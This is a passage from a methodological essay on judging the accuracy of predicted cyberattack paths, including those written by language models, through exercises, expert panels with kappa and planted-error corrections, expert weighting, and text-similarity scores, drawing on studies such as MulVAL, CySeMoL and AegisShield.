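| Possible (80 machines) | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible (119 machines) | 34 | 85 | 29% |

Machines that MulVAL had classified as impossible to take over were taken over more than three times as often as those it had classified as possible. Counted by machine, its precision was 8 percent (6 of 80 positive predictions were correct) and its recall was 15 percent (it predicted 6 of the 40 takeovers). MulVAL classified 91 of the 199 machines correctly. A baseline that classified every machine as impossible to take over would have been correct for 159, though it would have been useless to a defender.

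Sommestad and Sandström found two causes for the 34 missed takeovers. In every case, the attackers had used a vulnerability that Nexpose failed to report. When the researchers added these vulnerabilities by hand and ran MulVAL again, it still missed 27 of the 34, because its rules gave an intruder only an ordinary user's rights after an attack over the network, whereas these attacks gave full control immediately. With both faults corrected, MulVAL predicted all 40 takeovers, or 39 according to the paper's conclusion. That isn't a fair measure of what it could have predicted in advance, since the researchers already knew which vulnerabilities the attackers had used.

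An easier way to predict all 40 is to count a machine as predicted if MulVAL finds that the attacker can run code on it, with any level of rights. But this rule also counts the vast majority of the uncompromised machines as predicted.

The 34 errors were not independent, because they involve only seven vulnerabilities. The attackers used one of these to take 24 machines, and the table might look quite different if Nexpose had detected it. The exact ratio of three to one is therefore weak evidence of how attack-graph tools perform in general. There is better support for the finding that a single gap in the input can ruin the output, which applies to language models too. A model that receives a scanner's findings, like the Kubernetes tool, has no direct sign of a weakness that the scanner missed.

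After the missing vulnerabilities were added, MulVAL correctly predicted 13 takeovers, but none of its paths fully matched what the attackers had done. Checking only which machines were compromised would have missed this. MulVAL predicted that the attacker would gain limited access and then escalate privileges, or reuse an account from another machine, when he had actually gained full control at once.

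The 74 machines that MulVAL rated possible to compromise, but that the attackers did not compromise, are harder to interpret. The attackers had two days and rarely tried the reliable exploits in MulVAL's paths. Sometimes they scanned a machine and found nothing worth trying. Another team, or the same team in another week, might have compromised some of the 74. A defender of MulVAL could also argue that "possible" was never meant as a forecast, so no failed attack can count against it. Sommestad and Sandström answer that this does not account for the 34 compromised machines that MulVAL had rated impossible to compromise.

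### Exercise attackers and real ones

The two Swedish teams were security professionals working with permission. They included no malware writers, criminals running networks of hijacked computers, or disgruntled employees. They also had a deadline, which a ransomware group may not have, and no reason to fear arrest. If real attackers choose different routes, a log of the exercise is not ground truth for their behavior.

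Sommestad and Sandström accept that the teams were unrepresentative but doubt that this explains the result. MulVAL's creators had not specified which attackers its predictions applied to. The teams used publicly known exploits, and the scanner checks for publicly known vulnerabilities, so the tool and the attackers were reasonably well matched. Sommestad and Sandström also argue that accurate predictions should have some positive relation to what happened even with the wrong kind of attacker, but here the relation was negative.

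This reply is convincing for claims about feasibility. If a professional team takes over a machine with public tools, then the machine can be taken over, whoever the team was. The reply is much weaker for claims about likelihood. How often the teams tried a technique reflects their training, the two days they had and their instructions to look for keys, so a hospital shouldn't treat it as evidence of how often extortionists use that technique.

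Exercises are still useful because real attacks on any one network are rare and seldom fully recorded. In an exercise, the organisers can log every step, including failed attempts, and check the log. Sommestad and Sandström had screen recordings for half of the attackers, compared them with the written logs, and found very high agreement. The written logs' omissions were mostly scanning activity and some failed attempts, typically when an attacker had tried several ways into the same machine. These omissions didn't affect the count of compromised machines, but they would affect a study that scores predicted paths step by step. Such a study should record every screen rather than rely on attackers' written logs.

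## Review by a panel of security experts

An exercise like the Swedish one needs a realistic network, a team of attackers and several days, while a security expert can read the hospital path in an hour. Experts can also judge things that a trial on a copied network would not reveal, such as how often extortionists get in with a stolen password. But their verdicts are opinions, and how far readers can trust them depends on how the organisers collect them and whether anyone has tested the reviewers.

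### Setting up the panel

Suppose the analyst recruits five reviewers: two ransomware investigators, two penetration testers (people who break into clients' systems with permission) and someone who has run a hospital network. None of them built the model, wrote its instructions or works for anyone who did, because such a reviewer would partly be judging their own work.

The analyst then hides where each path came from. They mix the model's paths with paths that people wrote from the same announcement, add some paths with planted errors, and put them all into one format at about the same length. Otherwise the reviewers might recognise a model's layout, or find a path more persuasive because of extra detail that doesn't make it more accurate. The AEGIS team also hid the origin of its scenarios at CIDeX, as did the researchers who tested CySeMoL, an older attack-prediction tool.

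The reviewers answer three separate questions:

| Subject | Question | What a reviewer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feasibility | Could an attacker who has completed the earlier steps carry out this one on the system described? (yes, no, cannot tell) | A description of the network and its settings |
| Likelihood | In how many of 100 ransomware attacks on hospital groups would the intruder do this? | Experience of real cases, or data on them |
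| Completeness | Which techniques are missing from the model's list of 20? | Time to think of alternatives before seeing the list |

A single rating for "realism" would combine these, and even separate ratings can reflect one general impression, as they did at CIDeX. Asking about feasibility one step at a time makes that less likely. Reviewers should also be free to skip questions, because a penetration tester may know that a step works but not how often criminals use it.

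The "cannot tell" option matters for the hospital because nobody outside it knows whether its remote-access service accepts a password alone. A reviewer who can only answer yes or no has to guess. If two reviewers guess differently, they appear to disagree about the attack when they have only made different assumptions about the remote-access service.

Each panel member submits scores and reasons privately before the group discussion. In an open meeting, a senior or confident speaker can sway the others, so five votes may reflect only one person's opinion. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests how well language models do penetration testing, separated these stages when creating its answer key. Three penetration testers worked out their solutions separately, then settled their differences by discussion and a vote. The paper measured agreement on their initial answers.

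The analyst should publish both the private scores and the final verdict, since a three-to-two vote that a path is feasible is a much weaker finding than a unanimous one. The experts' reasons also matter, because they can show the analyst what to check. For example, if both dissenters believe that the hospital requires a second proof of identity, the analyst can ask the hospital whether it does.

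Some disagreement among experts is normal for this kind of material. In *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), three security analysts accepted or rejected language models' output on defenders' tasks. They disagreed more about tasks that combine several steps, such as reconstructing a sequence of events, than about simpler ones, such as pulling suspicious addresses out of a report. Judging an attack path is closer to reconstructing events, so anyone who asks only one expert may miss a good deal of disagreement.

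### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two of the reviewers judge the feasibility of 50 steps from several paths, and neither uses "cannot tell".

| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer A accepts | 40 | 4 |
| Reviewer A rejects | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 42 of the 50 steps, or 84 percent. That sounds good, but two people who accept nearly everything will agree often even if they pay no attention to the steps. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The formula, which *Operational Runtime Behavior Mining for Open-Source Supply Chain Security* (2026) applies to two rounds of labelling suspicious software, is

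κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce. Each reviewer accepts 44 of 50 steps, or 88 percent. If they handed out those verdicts at random, they would both accept a step 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4 percent of the time and both reject it 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4 percent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 78.9 percent, and

κ = (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) ≈ 0.24

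A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so these reviewers achieved about a quarter of the agreement possible beyond chance. If each had accepted half the steps and they had still agreed on 42, chance agreement would have been 50 percent and kappa would have been 0.68.

Kappa can be low even when reviewers are careful. When most steps are sound, there are few rejections to agree on, and a handful of verdicts can change the result. If the two reviewers had both rejected the same two of the eight disputed steps and split evenly on the other six, kappa would have been 0.50. The analyst should therefore publish the counts with the kappa. Here, each reviewer rejected six steps, but they agreed on only two, so their verdicts give little guidance on which steps to drop.

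Real experts also show high raw agreement but low kappa. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026), two experts scored 192 model-written explanations of web attacks. They gave identical scores 82 percent of the time for whether an explanation took the context into account, but kappa was only 0.41. For completeness, their scores were within one point of each other 99.5 percent of the time, but kappa was 0.24.

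Those figures are weighted kappas, which researchers use for ordered scales so that small disagreements count less than large ones. On a three-point scale, linear weights treat a one-point difference as half of a full disagreement, and quadratic weights treat it as a quarter. Sun and colleagues used linear weights, while *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* used quadratic ones, so the kappas from the two papers are not directly comparable.

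In that second study, two cybersecurity researchers separately checked 147 technique labels from 25 threat reports, and their kappa was 0.67. Annotators for *CTI2TTP* (2026), who decided whether each technique was present in a sentence, reached 0.76 before anyone settled their disagreements. The three testers in *PentestEval* scored above 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure for more than two people. The labellers had a text to work from, and the testers had precisely defined tasks. But reviewers of the hospital path have only an announcement and their experience, so the analyst should not assume they would agree as closely.

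### Agreement after calibration

If reviewers disagree because they understand the question differently, the organisers can calibrate them by explaining what each score means, working through examples and having them score again. Sun and colleagues did this while building a set of 240 web requests. Most were attack payloads, pieces of text that an attacker sends to a website to make it misbehave, and 40 were harmless. Three experts scored them, with these results for the scores on attacker intent:

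| Stage | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- |
| Separate scoring | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| Rescoring with fixed descriptions of what each score means | 0.53 to 0.65 |
| After feedback and discussion | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The increase in agreement between the first two stages probably reflects a real improvement. Sun and colleagues attribute the low initial agreement to differences in how the experts used the scale and which criteria they applied. Written descriptions can fix those differences without telling the experts what to conclude about a particular payload. The experts agreed fairly well on severity from the start, with a kappa between 0.71 and 0.80.

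The final figures are no longer independent evidence, because the three experts had discussed the same items and settled on common answers. They may have corrected real mistakes, or two of them may have deferred to the third, and kappa would be high either way. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the final figures show only convergence, and they rely instead on a fourth expert, who re-checked 200 entries. This expert's severity scores had a kappa of 0.82 with the agreed ones. For intent, the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for continuous scores, was 0.85.

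A check by a new expert is much better evidence if that expert scores the items without seeing the agreed answers. Even then, the check shows only that another expert can apply the same scoring rules. If the rules overrate some kind of attack, all four experts will overrate it.

The hospital panel can fix this by calibrating on practice paths and then having the reviewers score new ones privately. Because the reviewers would not have discussed the new paths, their kappa would show whether they now understand the questions in the same way.

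Besides consulting experts, Sun and colleagues submitted the payloads to deliberately vulnerable websites. Of the 200 attacks, 174 worked or at least triggered the expected mechanism, and nine failed. The results for the other 17 were inconclusive. Where a trial like this is possible, it is better evidence of feasibility than a vote by experts.

### Planted errors

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. To find out how often they are, the analyst can slip steps with known answers in among the model's. Suppose the panel passes 90 percent of the steps known to be sound, 60 percent of those known to be false, and 84 percent of the model's own steps. (This 84 percent is a pass rate and has nothing to do with the agreement rate above.) If *s* is the share of the model's steps that are sound, then

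0.84 = 0.90*s* + 0.60(1 − *s*)

*s* = (0.84 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.80

The panel passed 84 percent of the model's steps, but correcting for the panel's errors lowers the estimated share of sound steps to 80 percent. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction does not show which steps are sound. Of 100 steps from the model, the panel would pass 72 of the 80 sound ones and 12 of the 20 false ones. One in seven of the steps it passed would be false, and half of the 16 it rejected would be sound. Even with 80 percent of steps sound, a path of six steps would have only a 26 percent chance of being sound throughout if errors were independent.

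The estimate assumes that the answer key is right, that every step is clearly sound or clearly false, and that the reviewers cannot tell which steps were planted. It also requires enough planted steps. With 20 planted false steps, a pass rate of 60 percent means that the reviewers accepted 12. If they had accepted 14, the estimate would have fallen from 80 to 70 percent.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the panel catches the model's errors as often as planted ones. If the analyst plants crude errors, such as a Linux technique on a Windows computer, the reviewers will catch most of them and look more reliable than they are. The model's own errors may be subtler. If the panel passes 75 percent of those, the sound share is (0.84 − 0.75) / (0.90 − 0.75), or 60 percent. It is therefore worth making the planted errors realistic. The analyst could use steps that failed in a laboratory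 trial, or change one setting in the system description so that a step that used to work no longer does.

Planting false steps doesn't test whether reviewers notice omissions. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) checks lists of threats against two applications deliberately built with security flaws. Because the flaws are known, the researchers can count how many a list covers. The analyst could adapt this method to test a panel by removing some known flaws from such a list and counting how many of them the reviewers identify as missing.

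### Reviewers with diagrams and a model's advice

One experiment shows how planted errors work in practice and what can happen when reviewers have a language model to help them. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) presents the design of a study of security practitioners and a pilot with 41 master's students. The students read about two software tasks: updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying software on a Kubernetes cluster. For each task, they received five real threats and five made up by the researchers, and had to pick out the real ones.

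Mbaka and Tuma randomly assigned the students to four groups. Some received a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves through a system, some could ask GPT-3.5 Turbo for advice, some had both and some had neither. Average results over the two tasks were:

| Help available | Real threats accepted (of 10) | False threats accepted (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
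| Model's advice | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and model's advice | 8.1 | 7.4 |

On average, students with only the model's advice accepted two more real threats than students with no help, but also 1.6 more false ones. They judged 14.7 of the 20 threats correctly, against 14.3 without help, so the advice mostly made them more willing to accept threats, whether real or false. Students with both the diagram and the advice accepted real threats only seven percentage points more often than false ones. Correcting for the errors of such a panel would not give a usable estimate of the share of the model's steps that are sound, because a one-point change in the pass rate for those steps would move the estimate by 14 points.

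These numbers come from about ten students per group, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so the effect may differ in size for practitioners with a current model. Mbaka and Tuma's more relevant finding is that everyone who could consult the model accepted its first answer, and only 2 of these 21 students had hands-on security experience. The hospital panel's rules should therefore cover whether reviewers may consult a model, and should at least bar them from consulting the one that wrote the paths.

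The pilot also shows how hard it is to write a good false threat. In one example, an attacker without an account adds code to a GitHub repository. Mbaka and Tuma explain that the threat is false because branch protection rules would prevent it, but a repository's owner has to set these rules up. A reviewer who doesn't know whether the owner has done so can reasonably object to this. The system description therefore needs to include the facts that make a planted threat false.

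Results from the planned study of practitioners do not appear to have been published. In a related experiment, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (*Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, 2025) gave 98 students in two countries a mixture of real and fabricated threats, with no advice from a model. Participants rated data flow diagrams as more useful when they also had sequence diagrams, which show the order of events. But with both available, the data flow diagrams made no significant difference to how accurately participants judged the threats. Asking reviewers which materials helped them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their accuracy.

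### Fifteen experts and 169 attacks

Planted errors suit questions about feasibility, because a step either works or fails. Estimates of likelihood need a different test, because a single event can't show that an estimate of 70 percent was wrong. The analyst has to compare the estimates with how often the event happened over many attempts.

Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012), in *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, did so at Baltic Cyber Shield, an international defence exercise. Before it began, they asked participants how likely an attacker was to succeed in running his own code on a machine over the network. The questionnaire covered eight situations, one for every combination of three conditions: whether the attacker could use the targeted service as an ordinary user, whether the vulnerability was of high or medium severity, and whether the machine had a common form of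 memory protection. Fifteen people completed it. From their answers, Holm and colleagues derived an equation for the chance of success, in percent:

P = 62.59 + 14.21*A* + 3.69*E*

*A* is 1 if the attacker has user access and −1 if not, and *E* is 1 for a high-severity vulnerability and −1 for a medium one. The equation leaves out memory protection because it made no significant difference to the experts' answers.

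The exercise provided data on only one of the eight situations, the one with user access, a high-severity vulnerability and no memory protection. The equation gives a success rate of 80.5 percent for this situation. The attackers succeeded in 56 of 169 attempts, or 33.1 percent.

Part of the gap could come from the questionnaire's wording, which did not define an attack precisely. Some experts may have pictured a series of attempts instead of a single one. If a series counts as one attack, the success rate was 100 percent, because the attackers broke into each of the seven kinds of system at least once. The hospital panel's question about likelihood therefore has to specify what counts as one attack.

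The comparison has other weaknesses. Holm and colleagues had to reconstruct the number of attempts by grouping about 19,000 alarms from a detection program, and a different grouping rule would have changed the rate. They also did not know whether the attackers had user access to every service, but that uncertainty can't explain the whole gap, because the equation still gives 52 percent for an attacker without access.

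The success rate also varied greatly between systems, from 5.6 percent for one server to 77.8 percent for the external firewall. Conditions that the questionnaire left out must have had a large effect. Holm and colleagues asked the experts which conditions were missing, and no two experts named the same one.

The fifteen experts' estimates for this situation ranged from 50 to 99 percent, all above the observed rate, so averaging them could not have brought the result down to that rate. The experts agreed on a figure that was far too high, at least if an attack means a single attempt, even though Holm and colleagues take such agreement as a sign of expertise.

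### Weighting experts by test questions

Some of the fifteen experts were more accurate than others, and Holm and colleagues suggest giving those experts more weight. Credentials would not have identified them. The most accurate expert had 13 years of experience and rated his or her own competence at 3 out of 5, and many of the less accurate experts ranked higher on those measures.

Roger Cooke's classical method, described in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, instead weights experts by how they answer test questions to which only the organiser knows the answers. For each question, experts give three estimates: a low one, which they think the true value has a 5 percent chance of falling below; a middle one, which they think it is equally likely to fall above or below; and a high one, which they think it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding.

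These figures divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers. If *N* is the number of questions, *pᵢ* the expected share in range *i* and *sᵢ* the share that actually falls there, the organiser calculates

D = 2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The organiser calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

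With 20 questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2 has a calibration score of about 0.62. An expert whose counts are 6, 4, 4 and 6 gave ranges that were far too narrow and scores about 0.000001.

An expert could keep this score high by giving uselessly wide ranges. Cooke therefore multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product is the expert's weight, but experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The panel's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

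Holm and colleagues recommend this method but did not have the data to apply it. They asked for single figures, although some respondents said they would have preferred to give distributions, and the researchers could check only one situation. Weighting helps when some of the experts are right, but it can't correct an error they all share. With those single figures, no weighting could have brought the average below 50 percent, because nobody gave a lower estimate.

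For the hospital panel, the organiser could base test questions on an insurer's unpublished claims data, such as what share of last year's ransomware cases began with a stolen password. Accurate answers would be a reason to trust a reviewer's estimates for hospital groups in general, but a much weaker reason to trust the reviewer's judgement of how this particular intruder got in.

### Building a threat model and validating it

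AI developers face a similar problem when they write risk models, which describe how criminals might misuse their AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that experts' help in developing a risk model does not validate it, though developers often ask for such help and may then call the result validated. The paper scores the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, one of which concerns outside review of risk models. That criterion requires independent third parties with relevant expertise to review the final version and be accountable for their opinions of it. A company that does without outside review has to justify that choice.

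No company scored above 50 percent on this criterion, and five scored zero. Anthropic was one of three that scored 50 percent, but its policy mentioned independent validation of threat modelling only for the security of its models, not for the main dangers the models might pose.

The distinction matters because an expert who comments on a draft may never see what the developers did with the advice. The final version may leave out the expert's main objection and still name the expert. Even if the developers followed all the advice, the same expert is unlikely to notice what he forgot to mention the first time. Stelling and colleagues face a similar problem because their organisation, SaferAI, contributed to the policy of G42, one of the twelve companies. They disclose this, and readers can check their published reasons for each score.

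Experts were thoroughly involved in a study from the UK AI Security Institute, but only in building the evaluation. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models give criminals useful help with romance scams, impersonation of company executives and identity theft. They divided these crimes into six stages, from planning to scaling up, and wrote a sequence of 12 prompts for each scenario.

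Police and policy officials took part in workshops at six points in the work:

| Subject | What the experts did |
| --- | --- |
| Stages of the crime | Compared the points where AI might help with their operational experience |
| Choice of scenarios | Judged whether the scenarios covered varied and high-priority threats |
| Types of criminal | Reviewed the profiles and suggested limits on what each type could do |
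| Prompts | Checked whether the sequence resembled a real attack and suggested changes |
| Scoring rules | Checked the criteria and supplied examples for each level |
| Use of the scoring rules | Scored models' responses |

This is good evidence that the scenarios make sense to people who deal with fraud. The experts could also correct mistakes early, which a reviewer who sees only the finished product can't do. But the sessions included group discussion of drafts and how to improve them, so the officials' approval partly reflects their own contributions.

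Experts agreed closely when scoring whether a response gave a criminal something ready to use (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85), and somewhat less on whether it gathered information better than a web search would (0.76). The scoring rules drew on earlier workshops, so this agreement shows that experts could apply the rules consistently, not that the rules measure real danger. For the second question, Mai and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on the experts' intuition about what a search would find and did not compare the responses with real searches.

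The organisers can keep reviewers independent by dividing the experts at the start. Some would help to build the threat model, while the rest would see only the final version, with a few planted errors in it, and would sign written opinions. This would address the objection that few people know enough about a given crime to review a model of it, and that excluding everyone who helped would leave only weaker reviewers.

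## Comparing the model's paths with paths written by experts

Experts can also solve the problem themselves. The analyst gives three ransomware investigators the hospital group's announcement, asks each to write a path and a list of 20 techniques, as the model did, and then compares the model's answers with theirs. This can expose omissions that a reviewer of a finished list would overlook, because someone writing a list from scratch has to think of the alternatives. The investigators should work separately, as on the review panel, and they need the same information as the model.

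The resulting score measures how closely the model's paths match the experts' paths. It is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the experts are right, and nobody outside the hospital knows how often they are right.

### The CySeMoL test

CySeMoL (Cyber Security Modeling Language) is a program from the early 2010s that takes a description of an organisation's computer systems and estimates how likely attacks on them are to succeed. Its developers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, wanted to test it on systems for which they had no correct answers. They adapted Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether a questioner could tell its answers from a person's.

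Five penetration testers wrote attack paths for three system architectures, and so did CySeMoL. A second group of people then rated how reasonable each answer was, without knowing which ones came from the program. Unlike the questioner in Turing's test, they didn't have to guess which answers came from a machine. They rated CySeMoL's answers about as reasonable as a security professional's.

This design has an advantage over counting matches because a network usually has several good attack paths. Two competent testers may write different ones, and a program's path can get a high rating even if it resembles neither. The raters also score the testers' paths, which shows how good a standard for comparison they are. If the raters had found those paths poor, an equal rating for CySeMoL would have meant little.

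But the ratings could not show that an attacker would choose any of the paths, or that the paths would work, since nobody carried them out. A path can seem reasonable because it follows the usual pattern, and raters who share the testers' assumptions will make the same mistakes. With only three architectures, the program also had few chances to do worse than the testers, so similar ratings are weak evidence that the two are equally good.

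*Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment*, a thesis, repeated the design with CySeMoL's successor. Four experts and the program wrote attack paths for a model of a real industrial control system. The paths were put into a standard format, and a fifth expert graded how probable each one seemed. The program's paths again did as well as the experts'. With only one grader, the quality of the paths can't be separated from that person's taste. The test was also not independent, because the grader worked inside the company and the thesis was a joint project of ABB Enterprise Software and members of the team behind the program. The experts' overestimates at Baltic Cyber Shield are another reason to distrust such grades.

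### When simulations beat the experts

If correct answers exist, researchers can score both the experts and the program against them. *Empirical evaluation of a threat modeling language as a cybersecurity assessment tool* (Katsikeas, Rencelj Ling and colleagues, 2024) did this for coreLang, a language for describing ordinary IT systems. A program uses such a description to generate an attack graph and simulate attacks that spread through it. The researchers compared the simulations' assessments with those of human experts and random guessers.

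On average, the simulations did better than the experts, and both did significantly better than the guessers. Some experts still beat the simulations on particular questions. Katsikeas and colleagues present the experiment as an attempt to falsify coreLang, which would have failed if its simulations had done badly. They had developed the language and expected its simulations to be at least as correct as the experts, especially on complex systems.

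The correct answers appear to have come from training material for penetration testers. The project's page, *coreLang validation*, lists such data alongside the experts and the guessers, and an early abstract, *Evaluating the Correctness of a Domain-Specific Threat Modeling Language*, mentions "real-world data". Like the results of an exercise, these answers are better evidence that an attack is feasible than that it is likely, because somebody planted each weakness for trainees to find, and criminals may rarely encounter it in real systems.

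The result shows that scoring a simulation against experts' answers can mislead. Suppose a simulation answers eight of ten yes-or-no questions correctly and the experts' joint answers are right on six. On at least two questions, the simulation is right and the experts are wrong. An analyst who has only the experts' answers would mark the simulation wrong on those questions, and would give ten out of ten to a program that copied the experts' answers, including their mistakes.

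### Text similarity as a score

ATT&CK numbers are easy to compare, but experts often describe threats in their own words. One automatic solution is to have a language model turn each description into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with related meanings get similar lists. The usual score for two embeddings *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

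In a made-up example with only two numbers per list, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. Identical texts score 1, and unrelated ones should score near 0.

Grofsky (2025) used this score to test AegisShield, a tool in which GPT-4o writes threats under the six headings of Microsoft's STRIDE scheme. The headings are spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Grofsky compared the tool's threats with 243 expert-written threats from 15 published case studies in different industries. AegisShield ran 30 times on each case study and wrote 18 threats per run, or 8,100 in all. Grofsky compared each expert threat only with the 90 threats generated for the same case study under the same heading, which made 21,870 comparisons in all.

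The average similarity was 0.51. Grofsky set 0.7 as the threshold for a match, and 1,594 comparisons (about 7 percent) reached it. Yet AegisShield passed the test on 14 of the 15 case studies, because the rule for passing was lenient. A run counted as successful if at least one comparison reached 0.7, and a case study passed if significantly more than half of its runs were successful.

An average run involved about 49 comparisons. If each had only a 2 percent chance of reaching the threshold, independently of the others, about 63 percent of runs would still succeed. A successful run may therefore contain one threat like an expert's and 17 unlike any the experts wrote. The rule also doesn't account for how many of the experts' threats the tool missed. The failed case study, on connected devices in the energy sector, had 19 successful runs out of 30, too few to rule out a true success rate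 of one half.

One of the closest pairs was in the ninth case study, where a generated repudiation threat scored 0.89 against an expert's. The best-matching threats under that heading were about somebody altering or deleting logs to hide unauthorised activity. This concern is sensible, but it applies to almost any system that keeps logs. The high score shows that the tool and the expert raised the same general point, but not that an intruder could alter the logs on that system.

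The score can also miss small differences that decide whether a step works. Take two descriptions of step 2 of the hospital path:

- The intruder enters with a stolen password through the remote-access service, which does not require a second proof of identity.
- The intruder enters with a stolen password through the remote-access service, which requires a second proof of identity.

The two sentences have the same subject and nearly all the same words, so they would probably get a high similarity score. But the step is feasible in the first sentence, while in the second it is feasible only if the intruder also has the second proof.

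Scores also depend on the model that produces the embeddings. Of the several that Grofsky tried, one missed obvious matches and another gave very high scores to threats that had little in common. The one he chose gave the most reliable scores for these threats, although its publishers had already retired it because its embeddings were sometimes poor. A threshold of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean the same thing for every model, and an analyst who changes the embedding model has to reset the threshold by checking pairs by hand.

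Grofsky also found that AegisShield did not come closer to the experts when a case study described its system in more detail. Across the 15 case studies, the correlation between similarity and technical detail was −0.35, and no item in the descriptions had a correlation above 0.14. Fifteen cases are too few for the negative correlation to be reliable. Grofsky's explanation is that the case studies were too general, so the tool mostly wrote generalised threats.

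The tool's general threats may match the experts' general threats whatever the system. Comparing the tool's threats for one system with the experts' threats for a different system would be a simple control. If these mismatched pairs also averaged about 0.51, the score would mostly reflect how people write about security.

### Attack graphs drawn from the same logs

Researchers can compare the structure of a model's path with that of an expert's, as well as the wording. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, gave five language models the logs of five security exercises, each aimed at a different website, and had them draw attack graphs. Human professionals drew graphs of the same exercises. The models generally found 70 to 90 percent of the key nodes in the human graphs (points such as a web address, a weakness or a stage of the attack). They took 9 to 56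 seconds per graph, compared with 30 to 90 minutes for the humans.

The logs recorded what had happened in the exercises, so the models were reconstructing attacks rather than predicting them, as in the test with the Korean incident reports. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how closely the hospital path would resemble an expert's.

The percentage also depends on who decides which nodes are key. For one website, the human graph had 9 nodes and the five models' graphs had 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The three smallest could not have matched 70 percent of all 9 nodes unless some of their nodes covered several of the human's. The percentage does not count extra nodes in a model's graph. For another website, Claude Sonnet 4 marked four nodes as vulnerable and the human marked two. At least one of the model's four was only a part of the exercise report.

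Some differences between the models' paths and the experts' paths come from the professional habits of penetration testers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that models often left out stages such as the final report, and they praise graphs that included it. Penetration testers end their work by writing a report for the client, but attackers do not, so including the report makes a model's path more like an expert's without making it more like a real attack.

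### What a match or a mismatch means

The same problem can affect the hospital comparison. The model and the three investigators have probably learned from many of the same incident reports, and they all use ATT&CK. If all of them would name a stolen password as the first step for any hospital hit by ransomware, they would agree even when the intruder had come in through an unpatched server. Their agreement would show what people in the field expect but would not be evidence about this attack.

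The analyst can find out how much of the agreement is specific to the case by also comparing the experts with each other and with a baseline, such as a list of the 20 most common techniques. For example, two experts might share 11 of their 20 techniques on average, while the model shares 10 with each expert and the baseline shares 9. The model would then agree with the experts almost as much as they agree with each other, but it would share only one more technique with them than a list that anyone could have written without reading the announcement.

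A mismatch between the model's path and the expert's may not be the model's error, because the expert may have left something out. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, measured how much people overlook when they use STRIDE. Ten teams of master's students used Microsoft's catalogue of typical threats to analyse all or part of a digital publishing system for newspapers. Each team spent about 25 hours on average. Two security experts then worked out which threats in the catalogue applied and marked the teams' reports.

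| | Average per team | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct threats | 21.1 | 8 | 53 |
| Overlooked threats | 38.7 | 2 | 52 |
| Incorrect threats | 4.9 | 1 | 15 |

Most of what the student teams wrote was correct, but on average they missed nearly two-thirds of the threats that applied. Teams that spent more time did not find more of them. Professionals might do better than students, but one team found 53 correct threats, so the task was possible.

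Suppose a model finds all 60 threats that apply to such a system, and an analyst scores its output against the list of a team that found 21. The model's recall is 100 percent, but its precision is only 35 percent, because the analyst counts the other 39 threats as errors. A worse model that found only the team's 21 threats would score 100 percent on both.

The two experts' own standard had this kind of limit. A threat counted as correct only if it clearly matched an entry in the catalogue, so a team that identified a real threat outside the catalogue would have scored lower on precision.

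When the model's path differs from the experts', it is better to check both than to assume the model is wrong. The analyst can combine all their techniques in one list, remove duplicates, hide where each came from, and have someone judge each on its merits. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* similarly scored participants on whether the vulnerabilities they reported were valid. Ten professionals and several AI agents tested a live university network of about 8,000 machines. An agent called ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the professionals. It found 9 valid vulnerabilities, and 82 percent of its submissions were valid. If the researchers had scored ARTEMIS on its resemblance to the professionals, any vulnerability that only it found would have counted against it.

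### Estimating what every expert missed

Even a combined list omits paths that no expert thought of. Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate how many paths the experts missed. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half the fish in the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish.

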